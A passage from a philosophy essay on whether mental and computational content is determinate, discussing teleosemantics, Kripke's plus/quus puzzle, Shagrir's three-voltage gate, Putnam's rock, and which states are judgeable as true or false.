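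So teleosemantics can assign a single content, or close to one. But the dark speck, the insect and the meal all helped the mechanism spread during its history of selection. Picking out one of them requires a further principle about which part of that history matters, and it is hard to see what would show that one such principle is correct and the others are not.

### Magnetic bacteria

Dretske, who later combined information with function, saw a similar difficulty in much simpler organisms. Some ocean bacteria cannot live in water that contains oxygen. They have tiny internal magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so direct them down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water where the oxygen kills them. The internal magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate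 the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured them for indicating where there is no oxygen by indicating the direction of the field.

In 1986 Dretske concluded that determinate content requires the ability to learn. He reasoned that if an animal can always learn new signs of the same distant thing, its state cannot mean any fixed list of nearby signs. This requirement seems too demanding for perception, because Ewert reports that toads can tell the "worm" from the sideways stripe as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, before they have caught anything.

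Neander argues that the toad's visual state is about the object, because the visual system responds to a pattern of light as a means of responding to the object that reflects it, and not the other way round. This is a plausible way to exclude the retinal image as what the state represents, although critics doubt that it fits the rest of her theory. But it does not connect the bacteria's magnets with oxygen, because oxygen has no effect on a magnet, just as nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye.

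### Whether several contents are harmless

In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) develops his suggestion that the frog's state has several contents at once. He breaks the frog's evolutionary success into eight steps, from a dark speck crossing its field of view to the frog surviving and breeding. Each condition that the state had to match in this history gives it one content, and together these contents form a "mosaic" of norms.

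Manolo Martínez distinguishes two quantities that help explain why people's intuitions conflict. Suppose a frog enters the state 100 times, each time because of a small dark moving thing, and 80 of these things are insects worth one meal each.

- If the state means "small dark moving thing", it is true 100 times out of 100, and a true occurrence is worth 80/100 = 0.8 of a meal on average.
- If the state means "insect", it is true 80 times out of 100, and a true occurrence is worth 80/80 = 1 meal.

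The frog's state is more reliable if we read it as being about small dark things, but the frog's snapping makes more sense if we read the state as being about insects. Bergman suggests that a scientist studying how the frog processes information will naturally prefer the first reading, and one studying how it survives will prefer the second.

He also withdraws his earlier comparison with vagueness. It is unsettled whether any exact height is the cut-off for "tall", whereas the frog's state definitely meets the conditions for having each of its contents. The case for indeterminacy then rests on what content is supposed to explain, which seems to be a better basis for it.

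This is a reasonable view of frogs. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts indeterminacy as a problem for a theory only where science and common sense support a single content, and they arguably do not in the frog's case. But truth is usually thought to be all or nothing, while a state with several contents can be correct in one respect and incorrect in another. Bergman therefore suggests that correctness in a representation may not be the same as truth. If he is right, the frog's state can be a representation, but it lacks the single true-or-false content that a thought needs.

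### Properties that never come apart

Specks and insects can occur separately, but Fodor asked what would happen if, where the frog lives, all flies were small dark moving things and all such things were flies. Snapping at one would then have been exactly as useful as snapping at the other, so usefulness alone could not determine which the frog's state is about. The most extreme case is "triangular" and "trilateral". A closed figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides, so no animal could ever encounter one property without the other.

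Defenders of teleosemantics often appeal to Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* and selection *of*. If a toy lets only small balls fall through its holes, and all the small balls are green, then there is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because the colour does nothing to get them through. Likewise, natural selection may have favoured a response to one property and not to another that always accompanied it. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* argues that both sides in this debate have misapplied the distinction, and notes that Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked it in 2010.

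Suppose a bird has evolved to peck at triangular seeds. Its visual system might count either corners or sides. We could find out which by showing the bird broken figures, such as three corners with the middles of the sides missing, or three lines that stop just short of meeting. So there may well be a fact about which feature its visual system responds to. But a person can count a figure's corners to find out how many sides it has, so the feature that a mechanism uses need not be what the resulting state is about.

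Another reply is that the content of the bird's state need not distinguish "triangular" from "trilateral" if the bird can do nothing that depends on the difference. Teleosemantic theories usually specify the conditions under which a state is correct, and the two terms are correct of exactly the same figures. The reply seems right for the bird. But people can think that a figure has three angles and then work out that it must have three sides, so the two thoughts are different, and something other than their correctness conditions has to distinguish them.

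### What inference adds

Inferential-role theories, which Gilbert Harman, Ned Block and others developed, hold that a state's content depends wholly or partly on its role in reasoning. For example, a thought means "A and B" if the thinker is disposed to infer it from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from it. On this view, the thought about three angles and the thought about three sides differ in content because different things follow directly from them.

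Inference can settle whether someone is thinking of rabbits or, in Quine's alternative, undetached rabbit parts only if her logical concepts already have determinate contents. Suppose she sees a rabbit's ears at one end of a log and its tail at the other. If she is thinking of rabbits, she can conclude that the ears and the tail belong to the same one. If she is thinking of undetached rabbit parts, the ears are one part and the tail is another. This difference seems to show which she is thinking of, but Quine replied that we could also reinterpret her word "same" to mean "belonging to the same rabbit as", and everything she says would still be true.

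The best-known objection to inferential role theories is that they lead to holism, the view that the content of each thought depends on all of a person's other thoughts. If every inference counts, a farmer who learns that horses cannot vomit no longer means what he used to mean by "horse", and two farmers who seem to disagree about whether horses can sleep standing up are not talking about the same thing. Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this objection in 1992. A defender can say that only some inferences fix content, such as the inference from "horse" to "animal", but must then explain what makes those inferences special, and Quine argued that nothing does. It may be enough for the two farmers' thoughts to have similar contents, but it is hard to measure that similarity without finding some content they share.

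Holism is a serious problem for explaining communication, but it is less clearly a problem for determinacy, because a content that nobody else shares could still be definite. A more direct problem for determinacy is that reasoning about different things can have the same structure. Most defenders of inferential role add causes or functions to connect the farmer's thoughts with horses, but these bring back some of the original candidate contents.

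Bergman combines inference with evolutionary function to explain why human beliefs are more determinate than the states of frogs. He imagines a frog that learns to ignore specks when it has heard the pop of an air gun. If its state means "speck", the frog has learned to miss specks that are there, although it has become better at feeding itself. It is more natural to say that the state was about flies or food all along. Human beliefs have many possible sources and uses, so no single stimulus or action can fix what they mean. Bergman therefore takes a belief's content to be the condition that makes the belief useful whatever its owner does with it.

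This is a promising way to decide whether a state represents specks or food. It does not distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because any plan that succeeds if there is a rabbit also succeeds if there are undetached rabbit parts. It also does not depend on consciousness, so an unconscious state with many sources and many uses in reasoning would have content as determinate as that of a conscious belief.

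### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment (1987) tests whether content can depend on history. By chance, particles in a swamp form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate walks out and talks about philosophy, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so nothing selected his brain states for any function. According to standard teleosemantic theories, those states have no content, and he has no thoughts about philosophy or anything else.

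Most people find it very hard to accept that Swampman has no thoughts, but Millikan accepts it. She and Neander compare thought with water, which people in 1700 could easily imagine not being H2O, although it could not have been anything else. Papineau replies that teleosemantics describes what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. A critic can answer that if Swampman could have thoughts, thinking is not the same thing as having states with a certain history. Other philosophers keep functions but define them with little or no reference to history. Bence Nanay, for instance, holds roughly that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would help the organism to survive and reproduce.

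Removing the history does not deal with every version of the case. Mendelovici and Bourget imagine a duplicate of someone's brain that appears by chance in a life-sustaining box in space. It interacts with nothing and tracks nothing, yet it seems the duplicate would at first have many of the same thoughts as the original. An inferential-role theory can agree, at least about the part of content that depends on reasoning, since the duplicate would reason in the same way.

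These cases are evidence against making content depend on history, but the evidence is uneven. The intuition that Swampman's states have content is strong for his apparent thoughts and his experience of something red, but much weaker for the cells in his visual system that respond to edges. Someone could comfortably say that those cells represent nothing and merely do what representing cells do in other people. So history might matter to the unconscious representations that scientists describe even if it does not matter to thought.

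### Interpretation and explanatory use

Dennett thinks that even a suitable history would not give a state one real meaning. In his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, he describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When it accepts a coin, it enters a state, Q. In the United States, Q means that someone has inserted a quarter, and if a metal slug causes Q, the machine has made a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin also causes Q. If the new owners chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q now means that someone has inserted a quarter-balboa, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

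There may be no exact moment when Q's meaning changed, and Dennett sees no need for one. Nobody supposes that Q has a true meaning apart from what people use the machine for. Dennett argues that brains are no different, except that natural selection takes the place of the designers and owners. We interpret a state by asking what it is good for, and where several answers are equally good, there is no further fact about what it means. The Panamanian case has a definite answer only because the owners have definite purposes, and Dennett has to say that those purposes are also open to interpretation. He therefore gives up the idea that some fact beyond the best interpretation makes content determinate, for people as well as for frogs.

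Frances Egan's account is more closely tied to scientific practice. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she asks what assigning a content contributes to a computational explanation. She distinguishes the mathematical function that a mechanism computes from the everyday content that scientists attach to it. A theory of early vision might specify how certain cells compute a set of values from the light intensities on the retina. The claim that the result represents an edge is a "gloss" that connects the computation with what the scientists wanted to explain, such as how people see tables. A different scientific question could justify a different gloss, so the choice between "fly" and "small dark thing" depends on which of the frog's abilities someone is trying to explain.

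Neander objects that explanatory aims themselves have content. A scientist who wants to explain human vision has a different aim from one who wants to explain how geese fly. If aims settle which content a state has, something else must settle what the aims are about. She allows that one could accept Egan's view for states of parts of the brain and another view for the thoughts of whole people, but that would leave the thoughts unexplained.

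The objection is convincing against a theory of all content, but less so against Egan's account of computational psychology, which seems to describe well how scientists label an edge-detecting cell. On that account, scientists choose whether to say the cell represents an edge or a shadow, but the function it computes belongs to the cell itself. The account makes mathematical content determinate instead of everyday content, and it works only if there is a fact about which function the cell computes.

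## Whether a physical system computes one definite function

Egan's account depends on whether a system computes one definite function. A function here pairs each input with one output, as addition pairs 2 and 3 with 5. Even a pocket calculator, which seems obviously to compute addition, only ever does a limited number of sums, and these also fit functions that differ from addition on other inputs. We can also label the same physical behaviour in more than one way, so even a complete record of what a device does may fit several functions.

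### Plus and quus

Kripke developed the worry about limited use in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

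- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. She once said that 20 + 30 is 50, for example, and 20 quus 30 is also 50. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but denies that she meant plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that he grants her full knowledge of her past behaviour and her own mind, then asks which fact about them makes it true that she meant plus. If she still can't find one, he concludes that there isn't one.

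She might say she learned a general rule for adding two numbers, which is to count out a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting only for the heaps she has dealt with so far. Any further rule she offers to explain "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way.

### Dispositions, simplicity and machines

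Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always occur together, but plus and quus give different answers when either number is 57 or more. So perhaps what she meant depends on what she would have said. She was disposed to answer "125" before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, just as a glass is disposed to shatter before anyone drops it.

This rules out quus, but not a similar function with a higher limit. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Kripke's sceptic defines "skaddition" as a function that agrees with addition for all numbers small enough that she is disposed to add them, and otherwise gives 5. Her dispositions fit skaddition as well as addition.

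A defender can say that she would also give the sum of the longer numbers if she had a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke answers that nobody knows what she would do with such a brain, and she might go mad. If the defender adds that she would carry out her intentions towards the numbers, he is assuming that she intends to add them, which is what he had to show.

The second point is convincing, but the first seems too quick. She adds long numbers one column at a time, which requires only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. If she kept applying these, she would get the right answer however long the numbers were. But she is no more disposed to reach the ten-billionth column than to complete the whole sum, so the sceptic can ask why continuing in the same way would mean adding the digits there rather than writing a 5.

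Mistakes are also a problem for the dispositional reply. Suppose someone always says that 6 + 5 is 10, 6 + 6 is 11 and 6 + 7 is 12. We would normally say she means plus and gets these sums wrong. But if she means whatever function fits the answers she is disposed to give, she means some other function and her answers are all correct. Kripke thinks the underlying problem is that dispositions concern what she will say, while meaning plus determines what she ought to say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning creates obligations, but hardly any deny that it makes some answers correct and others incorrect.

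Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus, and that we should accept the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Kripke objects that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be right or wrong about, and the sceptic denies that there is one. David Lewis went further and proposed that the greater naturalness of addition is part of what makes it true that she means plus. This resembles Ryder's reply about rabbits, and it may be the best answer to the sceptic. But it needs a principle linking the naturalness of a function to what people mean, and nothing about her behaviour or psychology supplies one.

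We also can't fix the meaning of "plus" by saying that it is the function a machine computes. A machine has a finite number of parts, so beyond some size of number it gives no answer or a wrong one. Its behaviour therefore fits both addition and some function that differs from addition beyond that point. If a gear slips and the machine gives 5 for 2 + 2, we call this a malfunction because we already assume the machine is meant to add. If it computed whatever function matched all its outputs, including this one, it could never malfunction. The designer's intentions would settle which function it computes, but they are thoughts, and their content needs explaining too. For a brain, natural selection might take the designer's place, but it has acted on only a finite number of cases.

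Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". The solution he finds in Wittgenstein does not depend on any fact about the speaker alone. Other people may properly say that she means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs often enough. This condition does not determine which function a machine or a part of her brain computes.

### A gate with three voltage levels

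Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes an electronic gate whose two inputs and one output can each be at a high voltage (7 to 10 volts), a middle one (4 to 6) or a low one (0 to 3). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The example doesn't involve large numbers or breakdowns.

To treat the gate's behavior as logic, we have to decide which voltages count as "true". If only high voltage counts, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If middle and high voltages both count, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. The table shows everything the gate can do, with T for true and F for false.

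| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Only high is true (AND) | Middle and high are true (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | T, T → T | T, T → T |
| High | Middle | Middle | T, F → F | T, T → T |
| High | Low | Middle | T, F → F | T, F → T |
| Middle | High | Middle | F, T → F | T, T → T |
| Middle | Middle | Middle | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| Middle | Low | Middle | F, F → F | T, F → T |
| Low | High | Middle | F, T → F | F, T → T |
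| Low | Middle | Middle | F, F → F | F, T → T |
| Low | Low | Low | F, F → F | F, F → F |

Nothing about the voltages is in doubt here, and no further test of the gate could favour either column.

Shagrir combines this gate with another whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If only high counts as 1 and the other levels count as 0, the pair of gates adds two binary digits. Two high inputs produce a high output from the first gate and a middle output from the second, which we read as 10, the binary numeral for 2. If middle also counts as 1, we read the same outputs as 11, and the device is two OR gates side by side. So whether the device is adding depends on how we group its voltages.

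Two voltage levels are enough to produce a similar result. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf consider a gate whose output is high only if both inputs are high. It computes AND if high means true and OR if high means false. Some functions, such as NOT, stay the same when we swap true and false, but they become rarer as the number of inputs grows, from 4 of the 16 functions with two inputs to one in 65,536 of those with five. A circuit's size therefore doesn't protect it from this kind of indeterminacy.

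### Content, mechanism and surroundings

Shagrir thinks that content settles which function the gate computes. If the high voltage stands for one and the other two levels stand for zero, the gate computes AND. In a device where middle and high both stand for one, the same gate computes OR. In an earlier paper, *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), Shagrir accepts that some systems have internal states with no content, and says that what these systems compute is "truly" indeterminate.

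This is a natural way to describe a device that people have built for a purpose. But it doesn't help us use computation to explain what an unconscious state represents, because on Shagrir's view we need to know what the state represents before we can say what the system computes.

Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo use the mechanism to identify the computation instead. On their view, the gate computes what the first three columns of the table describe, which is more basic than AND or OR. Shagrir objects that a gate with two levels and a gate with three would then never compute the same thing, even if they did the same job in the same way. This is awkward for scientists, who often want to say that different systems perform the same computation. It seems acceptable for anyone who only wants a definite fact about the gate. However, the first three columns contain no numbers or truth values,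 so the view makes the computation determinate without giving the gate's states the mathematical content that Egan's account requires.

Piccinini looks at how the gate affects its surroundings. Suppose the output controls a mechanical arm that moves only if the output is high. Then the difference that matters is between high and any other output, and the gate computes AND. *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* similarly holds that causal facts of this kind determine what such a device computes, and that these are not facts about what represents what.

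Shagrir replies that the arm might move a long way when the output is high and a short way when it is middle. We would then have to decide whether a short movement counts as moving, which is the original problem again. Looking beyond the arm may not help, since a long movement might reach large apples and a short one small apples. He admits he has not shown that a system's surroundings can never settle which function it computes. It seems that they settle this when they respond to the gate in only two ways, but that they often respond in more.

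Fresco and colleagues describe a real example, a nerve cell in the locust that fires fastest when an approaching object reaches a certain size on the retina. This usually sets off an escape. Part of the cell adds two signals, one related to the object's size and the other to its speed. But adding the logarithms of two numbers is a way of multiplying the numbers. If signals of 2 and 3 produce 5, this could be the sum 2 + 3 = 5 or, if the signals are logarithms to base 10, the product 100 × 1,000 = 100,000.

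The neuroscientist Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues found evidence that the cell's incoming branches compress the signals, in one case roughly logarithmically, and that its outgoing part roughly reverses the compression. The cell as a whole therefore seems to multiply. Fresco and colleagues accept this, but argue that the part in the middle still computes both addition and multiplication. Its surroundings use the multiplication, and different surroundings could use the addition, perhaps even at the same time. If the surroundings also compute something, what they compute may be indeterminate. Scientists may then be able to say what one part computes only by assuming that the others compute certain functions.

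A biologist can describe what each part of the cell does to its signals without choosing between the two functions, so the choice matters little for explaining how locusts escape. It matters more for content, because if the middle part computes both functions, its output has two mathematical contents, much as Bergman thinks the frog's state has several everyday ones.

### Whether a rock computes everything

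Hilary Putnam and Searle made the much stronger claim that almost any object implements almost any computation. Searle suggested that a big enough wall implements the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the wall's physical states has the same structure as the program. Putnam gave a proof in 1988 for simple machines without inputs. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:06. The rock is always changing slightly, so its total physical state is different at each of the seven minute marks. We count its states at 12:00, 12:02, 12:04 and 12:06 as A, and its states at 12:01, 12:03 and 12:05 as B. The rock then goes through the sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the machine does. We could match it to any other sequence in the same way.

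If this were enough for computing, the claim that the brain computes would be trivial. Searle concluded that computation is something observers assign to the physical world rather than a feature of it.

The most influential reply comes from David Chalmers, whose account Shagrir sets out in detail. Chalmers requires the object's states to cause one another in the way the machine's rules describe, even in circumstances that never arise. The rock would still have to go from A to B if it had entered A on a slightly warmer day. If the machine has rules that it did not use between 12:00 and 12:06, the rock would have to follow those too whenever they applied. Putnam's rock does not meet these requirements, because his labels only describe what happened to it.

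Chalmers noticed that these conditions are still too weak, because any object containing a clock and a dial could meet them for every machine without inputs. So he also required a separate part of the object to correspond to each part of the machine's state. A complex machine's state has many parts, as a computer's memory does, so very few objects have the causal structure to implement one. A rock may still implement a machine with a single state, but that is harmless. Critics have asked for further limits on which physical states we may group together. Shagrir thinks Chalmers has largely succeeded, since nobody has shown that a rock meets the stronger conditions for every machine.

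The three-level gate meets Chalmers's conditions both as an AND gate and as an OR gate. Its inputs cause its outputs, and it would respond as the table describes even to inputs that it never receives. The conditions rule out descriptions that don't fit an object's causal structure, but this gate's causal structure fits both. Neither way of grouping the voltages is contrived, because each puts neighbouring voltages together. Lewis's appeal to naturalness doesn't favour either description, since AND and OR are equally simple.

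### Ross's argument that thinking is not physical

The American philosopher James Ross used Kripke's case to argue that some thinking cannot be wholly physical. His argument, in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), comes down to this:

1. Some thinking, such as adding or reasoning from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", is determinate in form.
2. No physical process is determinate in form.
3. So some thinking is not wholly a physical process.

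A process is determinate in form if there is a fact that it computes one function, such as addition, and not another that gives a different answer in even one case, however remote. The conclusion follows if "determinate" means the same in both premises.

Ross supports the second premise by arguing that whatever a physical process does is compatible with many functions, which differ in cases the process never reaches. One objection is that this shows only that we cannot tell which function the process computes, not that there is no fact about it. Ross's defenders can answer that Kripke's sceptic allows us to know all the relevant facts. But a physical process has causes, laws and surroundings as well as a record of behaviour, and Ross has to show that none of these could settle which function it computes. The failure of the proposals so far is some evidence for this, but not proof. The argument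 also doesn't cover small functions such as AND, which has only four cases. A device can go through all of them in a second, which leaves no unreached cases where the functions could differ. For AND, Ross would need something like Shagrir's gate, which shows only that some devices compute no single function when we consider them on their own.

Ross defends the first premise by arguing that denying it is self-defeating. Someone who says that people only ever approximate addition must have addition itself in mind, or she could not say what they are approximating. And if nobody ever really reasons in a valid form, nobody has validly concluded that the premise is false.

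This is a strong reason to believe that we do sometimes mean plus, but it does not explain what makes this true. The sceptic's question applies to the mind as much as to machines, since he can also ask what makes an immaterial process a case of adding and not quadding. One could answer that meaning plus is a basic state that we cannot explain in other terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kripke thought this answer might be impossible to refute but also "desperate", because it leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many sums. And if basic states of this kind are acceptable, we would need a further argument to show that a brain could not have them.

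The first premise is therefore more secure than the second. Neither refers to consciousness, so if someone could add two numbers unconsciously, and was really adding, Ross's argument would imply that this thinking was not wholly physical either.

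## When a content can be judged true or false

Even if the locust's nerve cell definitely multiplies, so that its output means that a certain product is 100,000, the locust cannot wonder whether the product is really that large. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for being able to accept or reject a content as true.

### Frege's judgeable contents

Frege introduced the idea in 1879 in *Begriffsschrift*, the book that founded modern logic. In its notation, a horizontal line marks a content, and a short vertical stroke at the left end of the line marks it as asserted. The stroke can stand before "opposite magnetic poles attract each other" or "there is a house", but not before "house", because "house" on its own gives us nothing to assert or deny. Michael Beaney's translation, excerpted in *Begriffsschrift Passages*, uses the word "judgeable" for contents that can be asserted or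 denied.

People can also entertain a judgeable content without judging it. Someone may believe that if the moon is at a right angle to the sun, it looks like a semicircle, without believing that the moon is at a right angle to the sun now. In 1910 Frege remarked that one could say "thought" instead of "judgeable content". By "thought" he meant what a person thinks, not the event of thinking it.

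Frege's condition rules out a frog's state that means only "fly", but not one that means "there is a fly to the left". The condition applies to contents, not to the creatures that have them. "The images in the two eyes differ by a tenth of a degree" is as judgeable, in Frege's sense, as "there is a house", although most people whose visual systems register such a difference can't make that judgment. So we need a further condition on the thinker.

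### The Generality Constraint

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the Generality Constraint in 1982. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. For example, someone who can think that the table is sharp and that the soup is hot can also think that the table is hot. This is because thinking uses concepts, and someone who could apply "hot" only to soup would not have the concept of being hot.

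Many philosophers accept a related principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* calls the conceptual constraint. When we describe what someone thinks, we should use only concepts she has. A child's brain may compare the images in her two eyes, but she has no concept of a retinal image, so she doesn't think that the images differ. The Generality Constraint also excludes the frog's state, if the frog can register a fly within reach but cannot think of a fly as asleep or of anything else as within reach.

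One worry is that the constraint also excludes ordinary people. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, discusses an example from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs rule out the third. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once. Evans held that someone who can't see the connection between two thoughts that share a concept doesn't grasp either of them, which would seem to imply, absurdly, that Lewis had no thoughts about Nassau Street. Evans could reply that Lewis was able to connect his beliefs but hadn't done so. This seems to answer the worry, unless some people have fragments that they could never connect.

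A bigger problem is that some states seem to satisfy the constraint without being thoughts. A visual system that can represent red on the left and green on the right can presumably also represent green on the left. Its states recombine as Evans requires, though over a small range of contents. This does not enable the system to doubt that there is green on the left. The constraint may well be necessary for thought, but it doesn't explain what judging is.

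### States cut off from reasoning

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, looked at what a state does instead of how its content is built. He called states "subdoxastic" if they help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs. One of his examples comes from experiments by Béla Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. The pattern looked flat when the copies were identical. When Julesz moved a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it, and the viewers could not say why. Their visual systems presumably had states that recorded how far the dots had moved, but the viewers had no beliefs about this.

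Stich found two differences between such states and beliefs. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it. Stich also called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", because people can combine any belief with almost any other to reach new conclusions. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule r is part of English grammar, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she comes to believe r, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if r is only a rule her brain uses to understand English, she won't conclude anything about Chomsky, although her brain has been using r since she was a child.

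The two differences don't always occur together. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men saw two nearly identical photographs of a girl and found her more attractive in the one where Hess had enlarged her pupils. They generally could not say what the difference was, though some might have noticed it if he had asked them about the pupils. So perhaps the information was not hidden from them the way a rule of grammar is. Stich still thinks they had no belief about the pupils before anyone asked, because a man who believed that her earlobes were also larger in that photograph would not have concluded that several of her features were larger.

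Stich thought that isolated states could still take part in some inference. Gilbert Harman had argued that vision involves inference all the way from the retina and that inference relates only beliefs, so even stimulations of the retina are beliefs. Stich agreed that early vision probably involves inference, but denied that only beliefs can take part in inference. His view seems better, because Harman had great difficulty saying what the retinal "beliefs" were about.

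Isolation comes in degrees, so it gives us no sharp boundary between beliefs and subdoxastic states. It also doesn't match the distinction between what we can and can't criticise as unreasonable. Some psychologists think that people detect cheats with a specialised mechanism that uses only a narrow range of information, yet we can still ask whether someone was reasonable to conclude that her neighbour was cheating. Conversely, if people's beliefs influence how things look to them, visual processing is not isolated from belief, but it would be odd to call someone's visual system unreasonable.

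### Access to consciousness

Declan Smithies makes this objection in *The Mental Lives of Zombies* and proposes that consciousness marks the boundary instead. According to his rational connection thesis, a state plays a rational role if and only if it is conscious or is the kind of state whose content can become the content of a conscious state. A state plays a rational role by giving its owner reasons to draw some conclusions and not others. The owner need not reason well, since bad reasoning is also open to criticism.

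Smithies supports the thesis by changing Stich's example in two ways. In the first version, the linguist consciously judges that r is part of English grammar, but this judgement is isolated, so she never concludes that Chomsky is mistaken. This is irrational, because what she accepts commits her to that conclusion. In the second version, r is well connected to her beliefs, but she cannot become aware of it. She finds herself concluding that Chomsky is mistaken, though she is not at all inclined to judge that r is true. Smithies thinks that r does not commit her to this conclusion, and that drawing it on this basis would even be irrational. If he is right, whether r commits her to the conclusion depends on whether r is accessible to consciousness rather than on how well it is connected to her other beliefs.

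The thesis includes a person's standing beliefs, because she can consciously judge what she believes, and it allows her to reason from them unconsciously. It excludes rules of grammar, the states of early vision, and every state of a zombie, an imaginary creature that functions just as a person does but has no experiences. Smithies grants that zombies would have states with content. He also thinks some unconscious states in people, such as those that guide the hand in reaching, have determinate content, so he doesn't believe content needs consciousness to be determinate.

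The first of his two cases is convincing, but the second is harder to assess. The linguist seems irrational because we imagine her with a conclusion she can't account for. But suppose that the inaccessible state changed whenever she met evidence against r, and that she gave up her conclusion about Chomsky as a result. It would then be more natural to say that she had a good reason she did not know about. In an extreme case, a zombie scientist would write out her premises, check them for errors, and withdraw her theory when an experiment contradicted it. It is hard to believe that nobody could sensibly call her theory reasonable or unreasonable.

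Smithies answers that rationality is tied to critical reflection, in which people examine their own beliefs and ask whether to keep them. That seems right about judging, because a person who can't consider a content can't accept or reject it. But the zombie scientist does something that looks exactly like reflection. To exclude her, Smithies has to assume that reflection requires experience, not just the ability to report and revise one's states. He regards the connection between consciousness and rationality as fundamental, so he doesn't try to derive it from anything else.

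A conscious state can have content that the person in that state can't judge true or false. Bourget (2017), in *The Rational Role of Experience*, imagines a headache that means "high blood pressure" because it is a sign of high blood pressure. The sufferer feels the headache, but she can't reason from that content unless she learns what such headaches indicate.

### Determinate but not judgeable, and judgeable but not determinate

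A state might also have a judgeable content that is not determinate. The table gives one way of placing examples of each combination.

| | Judgeable | Not judgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Determinate | The conscious thought that a table has a sharp edge | A tacit rule of grammar; a map-like state in an animal's brain |
| Not determinate | A half-formed standing belief | The firing of an edge-detecting cell |

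Philosophers dispute all of these placements to some degree. Even the conscious thought would move to the bottom row if Quine or Dennett were right about people. Neander's theory gives states like the edge-detecting cell's a definite content, so the cell would move to the top row if that theory were right, though almost nobody would move it to the left-hand column.

A tacit rule of grammar is one that a speaker's brain uses but that she can't state. On a standard account, which Smithies adopts, she tacitly knows a rule if the causes of her speech and understanding are organised in the same way as a theory containing the rule. Two people could then use exactly the same sentences but have different tacit rules, so there would be a fact about which rule each had. If one of them were a linguist, she might also come to believe her rule. The same content would then be judgeable in her belief but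 not in her tacit knowledge, so judgeability must depend on the thinker as well as on the content.

Stich's own account of representation would make the rule's content less definite. He holds that a state represents that p to the extent that it resembles the belief that p, and that how much resemblance is enough depends on the purposes of the investigation. John McDowell goes further and regards all content at this level as merely "as if". However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this goes against the practice of cognitive scientists.

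The map-like state is a harder case. Suppose an animal's brain contains a pattern whose parts are arranged like the places around its nest. If the pattern is a map of those places, its content is fairly determinate, and the map is wrong if it puts the stream on the wrong side of the nest. But the content isn't judgeable as it stands. A person with such a map in her head can judge that the stream is north of the nest, though this is just one of many judgements she could draw from the map.

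Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, deny that the animal's pattern represents anything. They point out that two rows of parked cars can have the same arrangement without either row representing the other. A paper map represents a city because people use it to find their way. They argue that nobody in the animal's brain uses the pattern, which merely helps to cause something else. Defenders of teleosemantics would answer that a mechanism that steers the animal by the pattern is using it, just as the frog's tongue mechanism uses the frog's state. That seems a reasonable sense of "use", but it brings back the question of which features of the surroundings the pattern must match for the mechanism to work.

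A man might have a half-formed belief that certain mushrooms are bad because his mother once took one out of his hand and told him it was bad. He has never considered whether this means that they are poisonous or that they taste horrible, and nothing in his behaviour favours either reading. He can still consider whether they are bad and agree that they are. If they are poisonous and also taste horrible, his belief is true on either reading, so its unsettled content doesn't matter. But if they taste horrible and are harmless, there is no fact about whether he was right.

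This is perhaps the most doubtful placement in the table. The man's belief might have a definite but unspecific content, such as that the mushrooms are bad to eat in some way. Or its content might be unsettled until someone asks him about it, so that what he then judges is a new and more definite thought. Bourget finds it plausible that standing beliefs have no content of their own that people can reason from, because people reason from the occurrent thoughts these beliefs produce. On Tim Crane's view, standing beliefs also have less definite content than conscious thoughts. Pitt would add that without a determinate content, the man has nothing to accept.

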